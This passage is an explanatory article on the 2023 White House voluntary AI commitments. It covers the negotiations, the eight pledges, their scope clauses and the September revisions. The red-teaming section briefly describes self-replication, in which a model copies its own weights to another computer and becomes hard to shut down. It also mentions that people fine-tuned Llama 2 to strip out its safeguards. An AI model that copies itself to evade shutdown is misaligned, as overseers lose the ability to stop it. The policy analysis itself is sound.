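# The 2023 White House voluntary AI commitments: how seven companies became fifteen, what they promised and how well they kept it

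## How the White House came to ask companies for pledges, spring and summer 2023

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary pledges to the White House about how they would test, protect and label their most advanced systems. The seven were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed a reworded version that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The pledges resulted from several months of contact between the Biden administration and the industry, when Congress had passed no general law on AI.

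The pledges concern generative models, which are AI systems that produce text, images, sound or video on request. The best-known kind is the large language model, which learns from vast amounts of text. VOA reported that all seven companies were building such models when they signed. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in July 2023, but newer models have since far surpassed it.

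Training a model produces its weights, a very large set of learned numbers. Anyone with the weights can run the model, so a thief who copies them gets most of what the developer paid for. Copying is also easy. A New York Times story, reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *7 tech firms agree to AI safeguards after pressure from White House*, noted that much of the software would fit on a thumb drive when compressed. Some companies, including Meta, publish the weights of certain models.

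Red-teaming means probing a model for dangerous abilities or failures. A tester might pose as someone planning a cyberattack and see how much the model helps. Company staff (internal red-teaming) or outside experts (external red-teaming) can do this. The practice comes from cybersecurity, where companies hire people to look for weaknesses before real attackers find them.

A voluntary commitment to a government is a public promise. No statute requires a company to make it, no inspector checks that the company keeps it, and breaking it brings no automatic penalty, so the main pressure to keep it is the risk to the company's reputation. Ben Buchanan, who became President Biden's special adviser on AI in June 2023, said in a podcast interview with the Washington AI Network (2024) that the companies had made their promises to the public as well as to the president, and that anyone could hold them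 to their word.

### From ChatGPT to the Roosevelt Room

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Microsoft quickly built the same abilities into its Bing search engine, and Google opened a rival chatbot, Bard, to users in the United States and Britain. In March 2023 various experts called for a pause in developing powerful AI systems, though few people expected one. Space War's *White House summons tech giants over AI dangers* (2023), a report from the news agency AFP, lists the worries of that spring: fraud with cloned voices and fake videos, the loss of office jobs, and companies releasing products faster than governments could respond. Some people also warned that AI could cause human extinction.

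In March 2023, Biden's science adviser, Arati Prabhakar, took a laptop into the Oval Office to show him what AI could do, according to *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar* (Levy, 2024). *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023) describes what may be the same session but dates it to April. Biden watched ChatGPT at work and saw fake videos of himself and an AI-generated picture of his dog. He "was as impressed and alarmed as anyone," his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, recalled in Fortune (2023).

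Talks with the companies had already begun at a lower level. In April, Anne Neuberger, the White House's chief cyber adviser, met executives from several firms, including OpenAI and Microsoft, to discuss the security risks of the new tools. According to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*, she also urged them to consider watermarking, which adds a hidden or visible mark identifying content as AI-made.

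On 4 May, Vice President Kamala Harris led a meeting with chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. Nine other senior officials attended, including Prabhakar, Reed, chief of staff Jeff Zients, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and national security adviser Jake Sullivan. The White House (2023) readout listed three main topics, all of which reappear in the July pledges: how open companies should be about their AI systems, how to evaluate the systems' safety, and how to secure them against attackers.

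Biden dropped in and told the executives that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger" and that he hoped they could "educate us as to what you think is most needed", as quoted in The Ghana Report's *White House tells tech CEOs they have ‘moral duty’ on AI*.

It is unclear whether anyone left the meeting with a list of pledges in mind. Buchanan said a year later that Biden and Harris had called the executives in to talk about the need for voluntary commitments. The readout, written the same day as the meeting, records only a promise by the executives to keep engaging with the administration. The White House's *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023), a transcript from the evening before, gives some support to Buchanan's version. A reporter asked whether the administration trusted the companies, given Silicon Valley's record with social media.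 An official replied that many of them had already spoken about their responsibilities, and that the White House wanted to discuss "how they're going to fulfill those pledges." She also announced a concrete promise by major AI companies to let thousands of people test their models in public that August at DEF CON, a large hacker convention in Las Vegas.

A second meeting, on cybersecurity threats and good practice, followed at the companies' request, according to the White House fact sheet of 21 July, which the policy database AGORA reproduces as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The fact sheet has no date or guest list for the meeting. The companies' interest is easy to understand. Ee and O'Brien point out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, that senior American officials were warning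 at the time that China and other adversaries might try to steal leading companies' models. Neuberger said that the government had briefed the leading labs on such threats.

On 20 June Biden met AI experts at a hotel in San Francisco. In his opening remarks (Biden, 2023, *Remarks in a Meeting With Business and Academic Leaders on Artificial Intelligence*), he mostly listed what his administration had done so far. He said he wanted to listen because he had "a lot to learn", and then asked the press to leave. In July Harris held a similar session with leaders of consumer, labour and civil rights groups.

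Before announcing the pledges, the administration also consulted twenty other governments, including Britain, Japan, India, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and the larger members of the European Union. Officials wanted the pledges to fit with work under way elsewhere, such as the G7 talks on AI that Japan was leading and the AI safety summit that Britain was about to host. The fact sheet lists the countries but not what they asked for, so it doesn't show whether the consultation changed the pledges.

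The ceremony took place on Friday 21 July in the Roosevelt Room of the White House. *Pool Reports of July 21, 2023* (Smith, 2023) lists the executives who stood with the president: Brad Smith of Microsoft, Kent Walker of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection, Nick Clegg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Adam Selipsky of Amazon Web Services. Biden spoke for about five and a half minutes and took no questions. He called the pledges real and concrete, and said the companies would carry them out immediately (Biden, 2023, *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*). He also called them only "a promising step", said that managing the risk would take new laws and oversight, and promised executive action within weeks.

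### Who negotiated the text

Buchanan said in an interview that after the May meeting "we then worked with them on those commitments", and that the companies came back with the result in July. On the White House side, Reed oversaw national AI policy as deputy chief of staff, according to his biography at Tech Policy Press. Zients was the public voice of the effort, and Neuberger handled the cyber questions. Aides to Biden and former President Barack Obama said Obama had also helped by preparing companies to accept testing before release, according to an NBC News report relayed by TheBlaze.

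The companies say the government ran the process. OpenAI wrote in *Moving AI governance forward* that the White House had coordinated it, and Clegg called it "White House-led". Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (2023) attributes the outcome to "months of behind-the-scenes lobbying", which could mean that the government lobbied the companies or that they lobbied the government. It is unclear from these accounts who drafted which clause.

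The text of the pledges is better evidence. Some of it clearly matches what officials had been asking for. Neuberger raised watermarking in April, and a pledge on marking AI-made audio and images appeared in July. On the May press call, the official talked about adapting red-teaming from cybersecurity to language models, and red-teaming became the first of the eight pledges. But Buchanan credited civil society with the idea behind the promise to publish reports on new models.

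The companies' influence shows most clearly in what the pledges omit. Microsoft said on the day of the announcement that it favoured a licensing regime for highly capable models and a national registry of high-risk systems, but the pledges include neither. They also set no rule on when a company may publish its model weights, a question on which Meta and most of the others disagreed. Ee and O'Brien found it unsurprising that the seven had reached no common position on this. It looks as if officials chose most of the subjects, while the wording was limited to what all seven companies would accept. That is an inference from the finished document, but it agrees with the judgment in the New York Times story that the rules were "largely the lowest common denominator" and that each company could interpret them differently.

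Experts told the Times that the pledges reflected what the companies were already doing. Bloomberg reported that the package formalised and expanded measures that major firms had begun to take, but a White House official told reporters that the pledges would change the status quo in some cases. These accounts could all be true if the pledges required something new from only a few of the seven companies.

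In 2024, Senator Ted Cruz argued that large AI companies were shaping Biden's policy from the inside, through staff with ties to their funders. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes one such tie. Buchanan had come to the White House from a Georgetown University research centre that got almost all its funding from the charity Open Philanthropy, whose main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was also an early investor in Anthropic. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and the senior staff. The article covers hiring and limits on chip exports to China, and offers no evidence about the pledges.

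### Why pledges came first

The administration wanted laws and said so at every stage, but it had little prospect of getting them soon. Members of Congress had introduced bills to license AI companies or create a new agency, but they were far from agreement, and Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer was still holding sessions to teach his colleagues the basics. The executive order that Biden would sign in October was still being drafted.

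Voluntary pledges could be made quickly because they needed neither a vote nor a rule-making procedure. Buchanan recalled Zients and others saying very early that "we cannot move at typical government speed on this issue". In *Starting With Private Sector Commitments Will Help the US Strike the Right* (2023), two analysts at ITIF, a technology think tank, likewise argued that officials and companies can write and refine such "soft law" much faster than statutes. European leaders also accepted that they would need voluntary promises until the AI Act took effect, even though it was much further along than anything in Congress.

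The White House also had limited legal power over the companies. Asked in 2024 whether companies would have to reveal where their training data came from, Buchanan said the government had no legal authority to make them tell the public, and that only Congress could grant it. For much of what the administration wanted in 2023, it could only ask. Asking was also the approach least likely to cause conflict, and the Times expected an executive order to meet more resistance from the industry than the pledges had.

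The companies had their own reasons to agree. According to the Times, the pledges let them signal that they were handling the technology thoughtfully and gave them a chance to forestall or shape future regulation. That second motive worried critics. James Steyer, who heads the nonprofit Common Sense Media, said that many tech companies do not "walk the walk" on voluntary pledges (O'Brien and Miller, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, 2023). Zients told NPR that the government would use "every lever" to enforce the pledges, but that it also needed legislation. NPR found no exact plan for holding a company to account (Michigan Public, *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI*, 2023).

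### Why these seven

The administration described the signatories as "seven leading AI companies", and the fact sheet contains no criteria for choosing them. The list seems to have started with the four firms at the May meeting, which officials had picked as being "at the forefront of AI innovation". Meta's absence from that meeting drew comment because the company was spending heavily on AI and telling investors so. An official told Fortune (2023) that the meeting was for "companies currently leading in the space".

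By July Meta had joined after all, along with Amazon and the startup Inflection. All seven companies built large general-purpose models, the kind the pledges covered. The July text names five existing models to show where the frontier was at the time, two from OpenAI and one each from Anthropic, Google and Amazon. Microsoft had no model on that list, but it had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and was selling products based on OpenAI's work. Meta was developing advanced models and giving some of them away, so it would have been awkward to leave it out of any agreement about frontier risks.

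Starting with the leading companies drew criticism. Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, told NPR that big established firms like such arrangements because they expect the rules to suit them, while newcomers have no say. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, objected that people with a financial stake in AI were leading the conversation. The White House had met unions and civil rights groups to hear their views, but it had negotiated with the companies. On the eve of the ceremony, officials would not confirm whether more firms were about to sign, but they said others would be welcome.

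## What the seven companies promised in July 2023

On the day of the ceremony, the White House published a fact sheet summarizing the pledges for the press and a separate document, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, containing all eight in full. All seven companies accepted the same wording, which OpenAI also posted on its website. They intended to keep the pledges until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

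The companies promised to:

1. Red-team their models, internally and externally, for misuse, societal harms and threats to national security.
2. Work towards sharing information with each other and with governments about risks, dangerous abilities and attempts to get around safeguards. Each company would set up or join a forum for developing common safety standards.
3. Protect the weights of unreleased models against hackers and disloyal staff.
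4. Encourage outsiders to find and report weaknesses, by offering bounties or prizes or by adding AI systems to an existing bug bounty programme.
5. Give users a way to tell whether sound, images or video came from an AI system. This could be a watermark or provenance data, which is a record of a file's origin.
6. Publish a report on each significant new model, covering its abilities, its limits, and what people should and shouldn't use it for.
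7. Give priority to research on societal risks, including bias, discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with major problems such as climate change and the early detection of cancer, and support the training of students and workers.

Some of these pledges are much firmer than others. The companies agreed to give access to model weights only to people whose jobs require it, to store the weights in a secure environment, and to run an insider-threat detection programme as good as the one protecting their most valuable trade secrets. On societal risks, they committed only "generally" to supporting their trust and safety teams and protecting children. It is hard to imagine what would break the eighth pledge.

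Other pledges also have gaps. The companies would mark only content from systems introduced after they developed a watermarking method, and they set no date for developing one. Morar and Trivedi (2023), in *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*, asked for target dates for this kind of work, because without them a company under competitive pressure has little reason to prioritize it. The bounty pledge lets each company decide which weaknesses it will pay for. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, pointed out a year later in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that a scheme that excluded many problems with models would arguably still comply.

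The information-sharing pledge obliges a company to take part in a forum, but not to share any particular fact there. Ee and O'Brien thought the pledge could still be useful because the White House's endorsement might ease researchers' worry that competition law might stop rival companies from cooperating on safety.

### The red-teaming pledge

The first pledge is the longest and most detailed. For all major public releases of new models within scope, the companies promised a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed red-teaming regime". Their own staff would do some of the testing, and they would also draw on "independent domain experts". The text doesn't define that phrase, but it presumably means people outside the company who know a dangerous subject well, such as virology or computer intrusion.

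Such people are useful because an AI engineer can see that a model has answered a question about a pathogen but usually can't judge whether the answer would work in a laboratory. Michael Depp, a researcher at the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, made a similar point in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). He wrote that these are mostly old problems to which companies are now adding AI, so testers will need very broad expertise but can build on existing work.

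The companies agreed to give "significant attention" to five areas of risk. The first is biological, chemical and radiological weapons, but not nuclear ones. A model could make such weapons easier to develop, obtain or use, so a good test compares people who have the model with people who don't. Meta later ran such a test and described it in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Teams of two had six hours to plan a fictitious biological or chemical attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had Llama 3, with web search, tools for running code and a library of hundreds of scientific papers. The model made no significant difference to their performance, and Meta concluded that releasing it carried a low risk.

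The second area is cyberattacks, meaning whether a model can help someone find a flaw in software, exploit it or run an operation. The companies added that the same abilities help defenders, so it might be appropriate to leave them in a product.

Third, the companies would examine what happens when a model interacts with other systems and uses tools, including whether it can control physical equipment. A model connected to a web browser or a machine can act directly instead of only writing text for a person to act on, so its mistakes can do damage before anyone reads them.

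The fourth area is self-replication, a model's ability to make copies of itself. To do this, a model would have to obtain its own weights, find a powerful enough computer and start running there, which could make it hard to shut down. This risk was more speculative than the others in 2023, and its inclusion in a government document shows that officials took worries about loss of control seriously. The fifth area, societal risk, includes bias and discrimination. Testers usually look for these in patterns across many ordinary answers, which requires different methods from trying to extract a recipe for a weapon.

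The companies also promised to describe their red-teaming and safety procedures in their model reports. Without those descriptions, outsiders can't tell a week of casual probing from months of expert work. The reports were to include safety evaluations, adversarial test results, significant limits on performance, and effects on fairness and bias. A company could leave out findings about dangerous abilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. This exception is sensible, since a detailed account of how a model helps with a weapon might help someone build one, but each company would decide for itself when the exception applied.

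### What the testing pledge leaves open

Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice-president of global affairs, said in the company's announcement that the commitments contributed "specific and concrete practices" to the debate about new laws. The red-teaming pledge is specific about what to look for but leaves almost everything about how to look for it to the companies.

The testing commitment sets no minimum number of hours, testers or attempts. A company could meet it by hiring two specialists for an afternoon, and could choose them itself and decide how much access to give them. O'Brien and Miller noted on the day of the announcement that some of the pledges called for outside oversight without any detail on who would carry it out. Bloomberg Government reported that companies would not need approval from any specific outside group before releasing a model.

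The timing of the testing is also vague. Developers often keep training a model until shortly before they release it, so an outside expert may test an early version that behaves differently from the final product. Ee and O'Brien raised two questions that the pledge doesn't settle: whether experts would be able to test the model immediately before its release, and whether a company's senior people would have to see the red-team results before deciding to release it.

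The pledges never require a company to hold back a model because of a test result. According to Bloomberg Government, companies only had to report risks such as bias or inappropriate use, not eliminate them. The introduction to the pledges mentions a duty to make sure products are safe before the public gets them, but none of the eight pledges sets a level of risk that would block a release. A company could learn that its new model gives real help to someone planning an attack, withhold the details as too dangerous to publish, release the model anyway, and still comply with the wording of the red-teaming and reporting pledges.

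The testing pledge also leaves out models that a company uses only internally. It covers "major public releases", so a company could build a model far more powerful than GPT-4 and let its own staff use it without ever red-teaming it. The pledge on weights does cover unreleased models, so the company would have to protect that model from theft but would not have to test what someone could do with it if they stole it.

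This vagueness later made the pledges hard to check. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, found that the text has no "decidable criteria" for whether a company has done enough, so they had to write their own to score the companies. They recommended that future commitments specify the goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it.

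### Which models the pledges covered

A scope clause near the top of the document greatly reduces what the companies had to do. Where a pledge mentions particular models, it applies only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The examples given of models that a new one would have to be more powerful than are GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for image generation, DALL-E 2.

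This limits five of the eight pledges: those on red-teaming, weights, bounties, content marking and model reports. The other three have no such limit because they concern the company's general conduct. It also means the pledges on testing and reporting covered no product that anyone could buy on 21 July 2023. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine told clients in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* that these pledges would apply only to the next generation of models. Tim Fist of CNAS added that they seemed to leave out narrow systems, such as those built for a single scientific task, however capable. He thought this was unavoidable because far too many companies could build a narrow system for the White House to get promises from them all, whereas only a few could build a frontier model, and most of those were among the seven signatories.

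The word "current" is ambiguous. It could mean current when the companies signed, which would fix the threshold at GPT-4's level in July 2023. Or it could mean current whenever a company releases a new model, which would raise the threshold with every advance in the industry.

Meta's Llama 2 falls outside the pledges on both readings. Meta released it three days before the ceremony, so it was not a new model, and it was also too weak to be covered. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) reported in *Llama 2* that its largest version scored 68.9 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, where GPT-4 scored 86.4. On a set of programming problems, it scored 29.9 to GPT-4's 67.0. Even if Meta had waited until August to release it, the pledges would not have required red-teaming or a report.

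Now take a model released in July 2024 that is slightly better than GPT-4 was a year earlier. If the line is fixed, the pledges cover it, and the developer has to bring in outside experts and publish a report. If the line moves, they don't, because OpenAI had by then released a stronger model, GPT-4o. The two models could be equally useful to a criminal, yet the company's duties would depend on what a competitor had released in the meantime. (A model that only equalled GPT-4 would escape on both readings, since the clause requires it to be more powerful.)

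Each reading has some support in the text. The named models and the phrase "any currently released models" suggest that the threshold was fixed on the day of signing. But the names come after "e.g.", so they could just be examples of a frontier that everyone expected to move. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, took the second view. They described the reporting pledge as covering models more powerful than the state of the art "at the time", and judged that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro almost certainly qualified. Google was advertising that model as the leader on common benchmarks, so it would have qualified under a fixed threshold too.

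When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a model report, a spokesperson told TechCrunch that it was "not a frontier model", according to an excerpt on the news site AllSides (2025). That reasoning works if the frontier moves as better models come out. If it is fixed at the original GPT-4, a stronger successor would have needed a report even if OpenAI already had something better.

Neither reading makes a very good rule. A fixed line becomes stricter over time as even cheap, ordinary models pass it, and GPT-4's abilities are now far behind the frontier. With a moving line, a company that always stays just behind the leader never has to test or report on anything. The text also gives no way to measure "overall more powerful", so a company whose model is stronger at programming but weaker on general knowledge would have to decide for itself whether it was in scope. The White House's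 *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023) replaced the industry frontier with each company's own most advanced model.

### The fact sheet's broader wording

On its own, the fact sheet makes the commitments look broader than they were. In the version CNAS reprinted with its researchers' comments, the companies commit to testing "their AI systems before their release" and to reporting publicly on what those systems can do. The fact sheet doesn't limit this to frontier systems, so the promise seems to cover everything the companies make. Fist found the limit in the accompanying document and warned that it excluded any system no more capable than GPT-4.

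The fact sheet and the full text differ most clearly on AI-generated content. According to the fact sheet, users would know when content is AI-generated. In the full text, the companies promised this only for audio and visual material, and they exempted the default voices of AI assistants and anything readily distinguishable from reality. The promise left out written text, the main product of most of the seven companies. Axios nevertheless reported in *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) that the mechanisms would identify "text, images or other creations". Caleb Withers of CNAS called the omission a missed opportunity, though he noted that paraphrasing can defeat a watermark in text. Ee and O'Brien pointed out that campaigns to spread false written stories would remain a concern. They couldn't tell whether technical or political obstacles had kept text out.

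The fact sheet also goes beyond the pledges on model weights. It records that the companies agreed they should release weights only when they intend to and after considering security risks. In the full text, they promise only to reduce the risk of "unsanctioned release". Paul Scharre, also of CNAS, thought that even the fact sheet's version left "a gaping hole", because a company could still publish a dangerous model on purpose. He wrote that someone had put an uncensored version of a Llama 2 variant online within a day of Llama 2's release. Fist explained that anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to bring back behaviour that the developer had suppressed.

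Publishing the weights also weakens the bounty pledge. A company that runs a model on its own servers can fix a reported flaw for everyone at once, but each user of a model like Llama 2 has to fix their own copy. Depp warned that attackers might learn where to look from a badly handled report.

### Early reactions, and the objection that little was new

The first outside commentators were mostly polite about the pledges but doubtful about enforcement. Axios could find no metrics for judging whether a company had kept its word, and the White House could not say when companies would report on themselves or when anyone else would check. Axios also listed subjects the pledges did not cover, including training data, payment for copyright holders and the effect of AI on jobs. Morar and Trivedi, of New America's Open Technology Institute, wanted independent audits and objected that the companies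 could choose whether to consult advocates and academics. The privacy group EPIC said in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) that voluntary commitments were "not enough".

Researchers who specialised in frontier AI were more positive. Fist said the commitments deserved applause, but he wanted companies to have a way to prove they had met them, especially on security, where a measure that exists on paper may not stop a determined thief. Scharre called the commitments a valuable first step that had to lead to binding rules. Ee and O'Brien thought it notable that the government had aimed so explicitly at frontier models, and were unsure whether the pledges would help or hinder regulation.

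A more damaging objection was that the companies had promised to do what they were already doing. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, judged all the commitments except watermarking relatively easy to fulfil, and suggested that some companies could already claim to have fulfilled them. It noted that many established firms used independent testers and some published papers on the risks of their work.

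There is good evidence that at least two signatories were already red-teaming their models before they signed. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), published four months before the ceremony, OpenAI thanked about forty expert testers by name for probing early versions of the model. Touvron and colleagues report that Meta had more than 350 people red-team Llama 2 and delayed one mid-sized version because it had not had time to test it sufficiently. That delay went further than the pledge Meta was about to sign, which never requires a company to delay anything. The companies also had a commercial reason to protect their model weights even without the pledge, since Fist put the cost of training a frontier model at tens of millions of dollars.

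The objection is weaker for watermarking, which The Batch accepted was new work for most of the companies. We also can't infer much about the other five companies from testing by OpenAI and Meta. There was no record of what each company did before it signed, and the White House didn't ask for one. Wang and colleagues therefore recommended that companies report what they have done on each commitment within six months of making it, partly to show whether they had changed anything. Without such reports, an outsider can see that a company red-teamed a model in 2024 but can't tell whether it would have done so if it hadn't signed.

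Even a promise to continue an existing practice can be useful, because companies sometimes stop. Brandie Nonnecke, a technology policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, noted that technology firms had recently been cutting trust and safety staff and making outside research harder. In *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* (2023), she argued that the pledges would generate documents that auditors and the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, could use. She added that voluntary disclosure avoids a legal problem. A court had struck down a Maryland law forcing online platforms to publish information about political advertisements because it compelled speech, and a law forcing AI companies to open up their data and models might also be struck down. She admitted that companies had strong financial reasons to write flattering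 reports about themselves.

The Gemini case supports her to some extent. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model report. Nolan and Kahn could compare that release with the wording Google had accepted in 2023, list what the missing report should have contained, and ask the company where it was. Google replied on 2 April that a report was "forthcoming", but had still not published one a week later. The White House pledge was the earliest of three standards available, because Google had also made similar promises to the G7 and at a summit in Seoul. A missing report is also the easiest kind of lapse to notice. If a company had cut its red-teaming from six months to one week, or let too many employees copy its weights, a journalist would have had no document to look for.

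## How the September 2023 text differed

On 12 September 2023 eight more companies made pledges to the White House: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The document they accepted, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, has the same eight pledges in the same order as the July text, with mostly identical sentences. The only differences are one rewritten sentence and a few insertions, but they change which models the pledges cover and how thoroughly a company has to test them.

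The administration didn't mention the new wording. The White House fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), announced a "second round" of commitments and summarized them almost exactly as the July fact sheet had. Reporters and lawyers took the two texts to be equivalent. Axios' *More tech companies take White House AI safety pledge* (2023) called the pledges "similar" to July's, and a law firm's summary, Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023), described them as "mirroring" the earlier ones. According to MeriTalk's *Biden Secures Eight More Big Tech AI Commitments*, the first seven companies had agreed to "the same eight pledges". That is a fair description of the headings, but the text around them had changed in five places.

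| Part of the text | July 2023 | September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the pledges | "AI technology" | "generative AI (foundation) model technology" |
| Differences between companies | No mention | Responsibilities depend on a company's role, and the handling of risks depends on what each system can do |
| Models covered | Those more powerful than the industry frontier, with GPT-4 and four others as examples | Those more powerful than the signing company's own most advanced model, with no examples |
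| Red-teaming and information sharing | No special condition | Consistent with "privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations" |
| Five risk areas for red-teaming | "Significant attention" to all five | The same, but only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case" |

### What stayed the same

The pledges on model weights, bounties, content marking, model reports, societal research and society's major problems match July's word for word. The expiry clause, which keeps the pledges in effect until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force, is also identical. The five risk areas are the same, and the companies still promised to draw on independent experts for every major public release of a covered model.

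The September text also sets no minimum amount of testing, no level of risk that would stop a release and no date for watermarks. It keeps some of July's language about the frontier. All eight companies agreed to support research on "frontier AI systems", although several of them didn't build any and the scope clause no longer mentions a frontier.

The September document omits the July document's opening page, where the White House states that companies have a duty to make their products safe and that the pledges are only a first step towards binding obligations. The administration still planned to pursue legislation. Its September fact sheet calls the pledges a bridge to government action and repeats the plans for an executive order and new laws. The fact sheet is a little gentler in tone, though, and omits the administration's promise in the July version, as reprinted by CNAS, to keep reminding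 the companies of their responsibilities.

### Which models the new scope clause covers

The September scope clause compares a new model with the company's own best rather than the best in the industry, as the July clause does. This is a much lower threshold for a company some way behind the leaders.

Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, had weaker models than GPT-4 in September 2023. If it then trained a better model that still fell short of GPT-4, the July wording would not have committed it to anything for that model. The September wording would have committed it to red-teaming, a bounty scheme, a report and guarding the weights before release. The same would apply to each new best model, whether or not Cohere ever caught up with OpenAI.

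Neither text names a test, but scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice test on which GPT-4 got 86.4, can illustrate the difference. If a company whose best model scores 69 released one that scores 75, only the September clause would cover the new model. If OpenAI, with GPT-4 already on sale, released a cheaper model that scores 80, neither clause would cover it, because OpenAI already has a better one. If both companies had signed the September text, only the weaker new model would need outside testing.

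Whether the September rule is sensible depends on where the danger comes from. The July clause makes sense if a model is dangerous mainly when it can do something no available model can, since a criminal who already has access to GPT-4 gains little from a weaker rival. But a weaker model can be easier to misuse. The uncensored variant of Llama 2 was much less capable than GPT-4, yet anyone could run it privately, with no company monitoring its use. A developer also knows least about a model that surpasses everything it has built before, which is a reason to test at the point the September clause specifies. The drawback is that the pledges no longer focus explicitly on frontier models.

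The September clause covers everything the July clause covers and more if both thresholds are measured at the same time, since a model more powerful than any other in the industry must also be more powerful than its own maker's earlier models. But the revised clause still doesn't define "current." If the July threshold stays fixed at GPT-4's level while a company's own threshold rises with each release, then after a few years the July clause will cover mid-range models that the September clause doesn't.

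The other reason is that the July examples refer to "released" models, whereas the September clause refers to the best model a company has "produced". A company could train a powerful model, keep it for its own staff, and release a smaller one that is still more powerful than anything else on the market. Read literally, the September clause wouldn't cover the smaller model, because the company had already produced a better one.

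Stability AI, the British company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, is a harder case than Cohere. The July text uses DALL-E 2, which was already more than a year old, as a separate threshold for image generators, so a good new image model might have passed it even if it came from a small company. The September text has no such threshold. A company that makes both image and language models, as Stability AI did, has to decide whether to compare a new image generator with its best existing one or with its best model of any kind. The choice matters because the pledge to mark AI-made images applies only to systems within scope.

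The September text's new description of its subject could also exclude some models again. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks, so a company that makes only a narrow generative tool, such as one that designs molecules, could now argue that the pledges don't cover its technology, even if each new version beats the last. The July text seemed to leave out narrow systems because they lacked GPT-4's breadth. With GPT-4 gone from the clause, the word "foundation" is the main remaining basis for excluding them.

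### How the new qualifiers narrow the testing

A company with a newly covered model can do less testing than the July text required. The words "where relevant" reduce the required testing most, because each company decides which of the five risk areas are relevant to its model.

Skipping some tests is common sense. An image generator can't copy itself onto another computer, so testing it for that would waste money. But a company could easily skip too much. Cohere, for example, could argue that biological weapons are irrelevant to its models because customers use them to search documents and answer routine questions. The models might still have picked up a lot of microbiology from their training text. Testing is the only reliable way to find out what a model can do, so a company that skips an area as irrelevant is partly guessing. The text also gives no guidance for cases where a model's capabilities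 suggest that an area is relevant but its intended use suggests that it isn't.

In a statement for the British AI safety summit, OpenAI reported that it had tested whether DALL-E 3, its next image generator, could provide visual information useful for developing, acquiring or dispersing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It described this work as within the scope of its voluntary commitments. Few people would think of an image generator as a weapons risk, so Stability AI could plausibly have judged such risks irrelevant to a similar product and skipped the tests without breaking its commitments.

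The exception lets a company drop subjects from its red-teaming, but the company must still red-team the model, bring in independent experts and describe its procedures in the model report. A careful reader of the report might notice that a subject is missing, though the company doesn't have to explain why.

Wang and colleagues checked whether each company's red-teaming had covered all the listed risks, but they quoted the July list for every company, and that list lacks the September text's exception. Cohere and Stability AI, which both signed in September, got credit for external red-teaming but not for covering the risks. Either company could fail the second test without breaking the promise it had signed.

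The condition about laws and contracts is harder to assess. Companies have to obey privacy law anyway, and both texts open by stating that the pledges are consistent with existing laws. Contracts are the real addition, because a company chooses which ones to sign. A customer might forbid its supplier to let outside testers near confidential data, or a developer's licence might stop a customer from passing on what it learned about a model's weaknesses. Such restrictions can be legitimate. Wang and colleagues accept that a company may lack the authority to disclose information it has shared with a government or another company. But a company could also agree to a strict confidentiality clause and later cite it as a reason for sharing very little. (It is unclear whether "privacy" describes only the laws or the regulations and contracts as well. If it describes all three, the exception is much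 smaller.)

The condition is weaker than it looks because of where it appears. In the red-teaming pledge, it is in a sentence about what companies "understand", just before the sentences that commit them to act. In the information-sharing pledge, it applies to what an industry forum "can" do, which was already optional in July. On a strict reading, then, neither insertion cancels a duty. A company's lawyers would probably still rely on the condition, and the White House had appointed nobody to decide whether they were right.

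The broadest qualifier is the new sentence in the introduction. It recognises that "different AI actors have different responsibilities depending on their roles", and that companies should prioritise and manage risks under each commitment according to what each system can do. It therefore affects even the six pledges whose own wording is unchanged. A company with a less capable model could argue that its weights need less protection than OpenAI's. That may well be right, but the July text provided no basis for the argument.

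### Companies that run other companies' models

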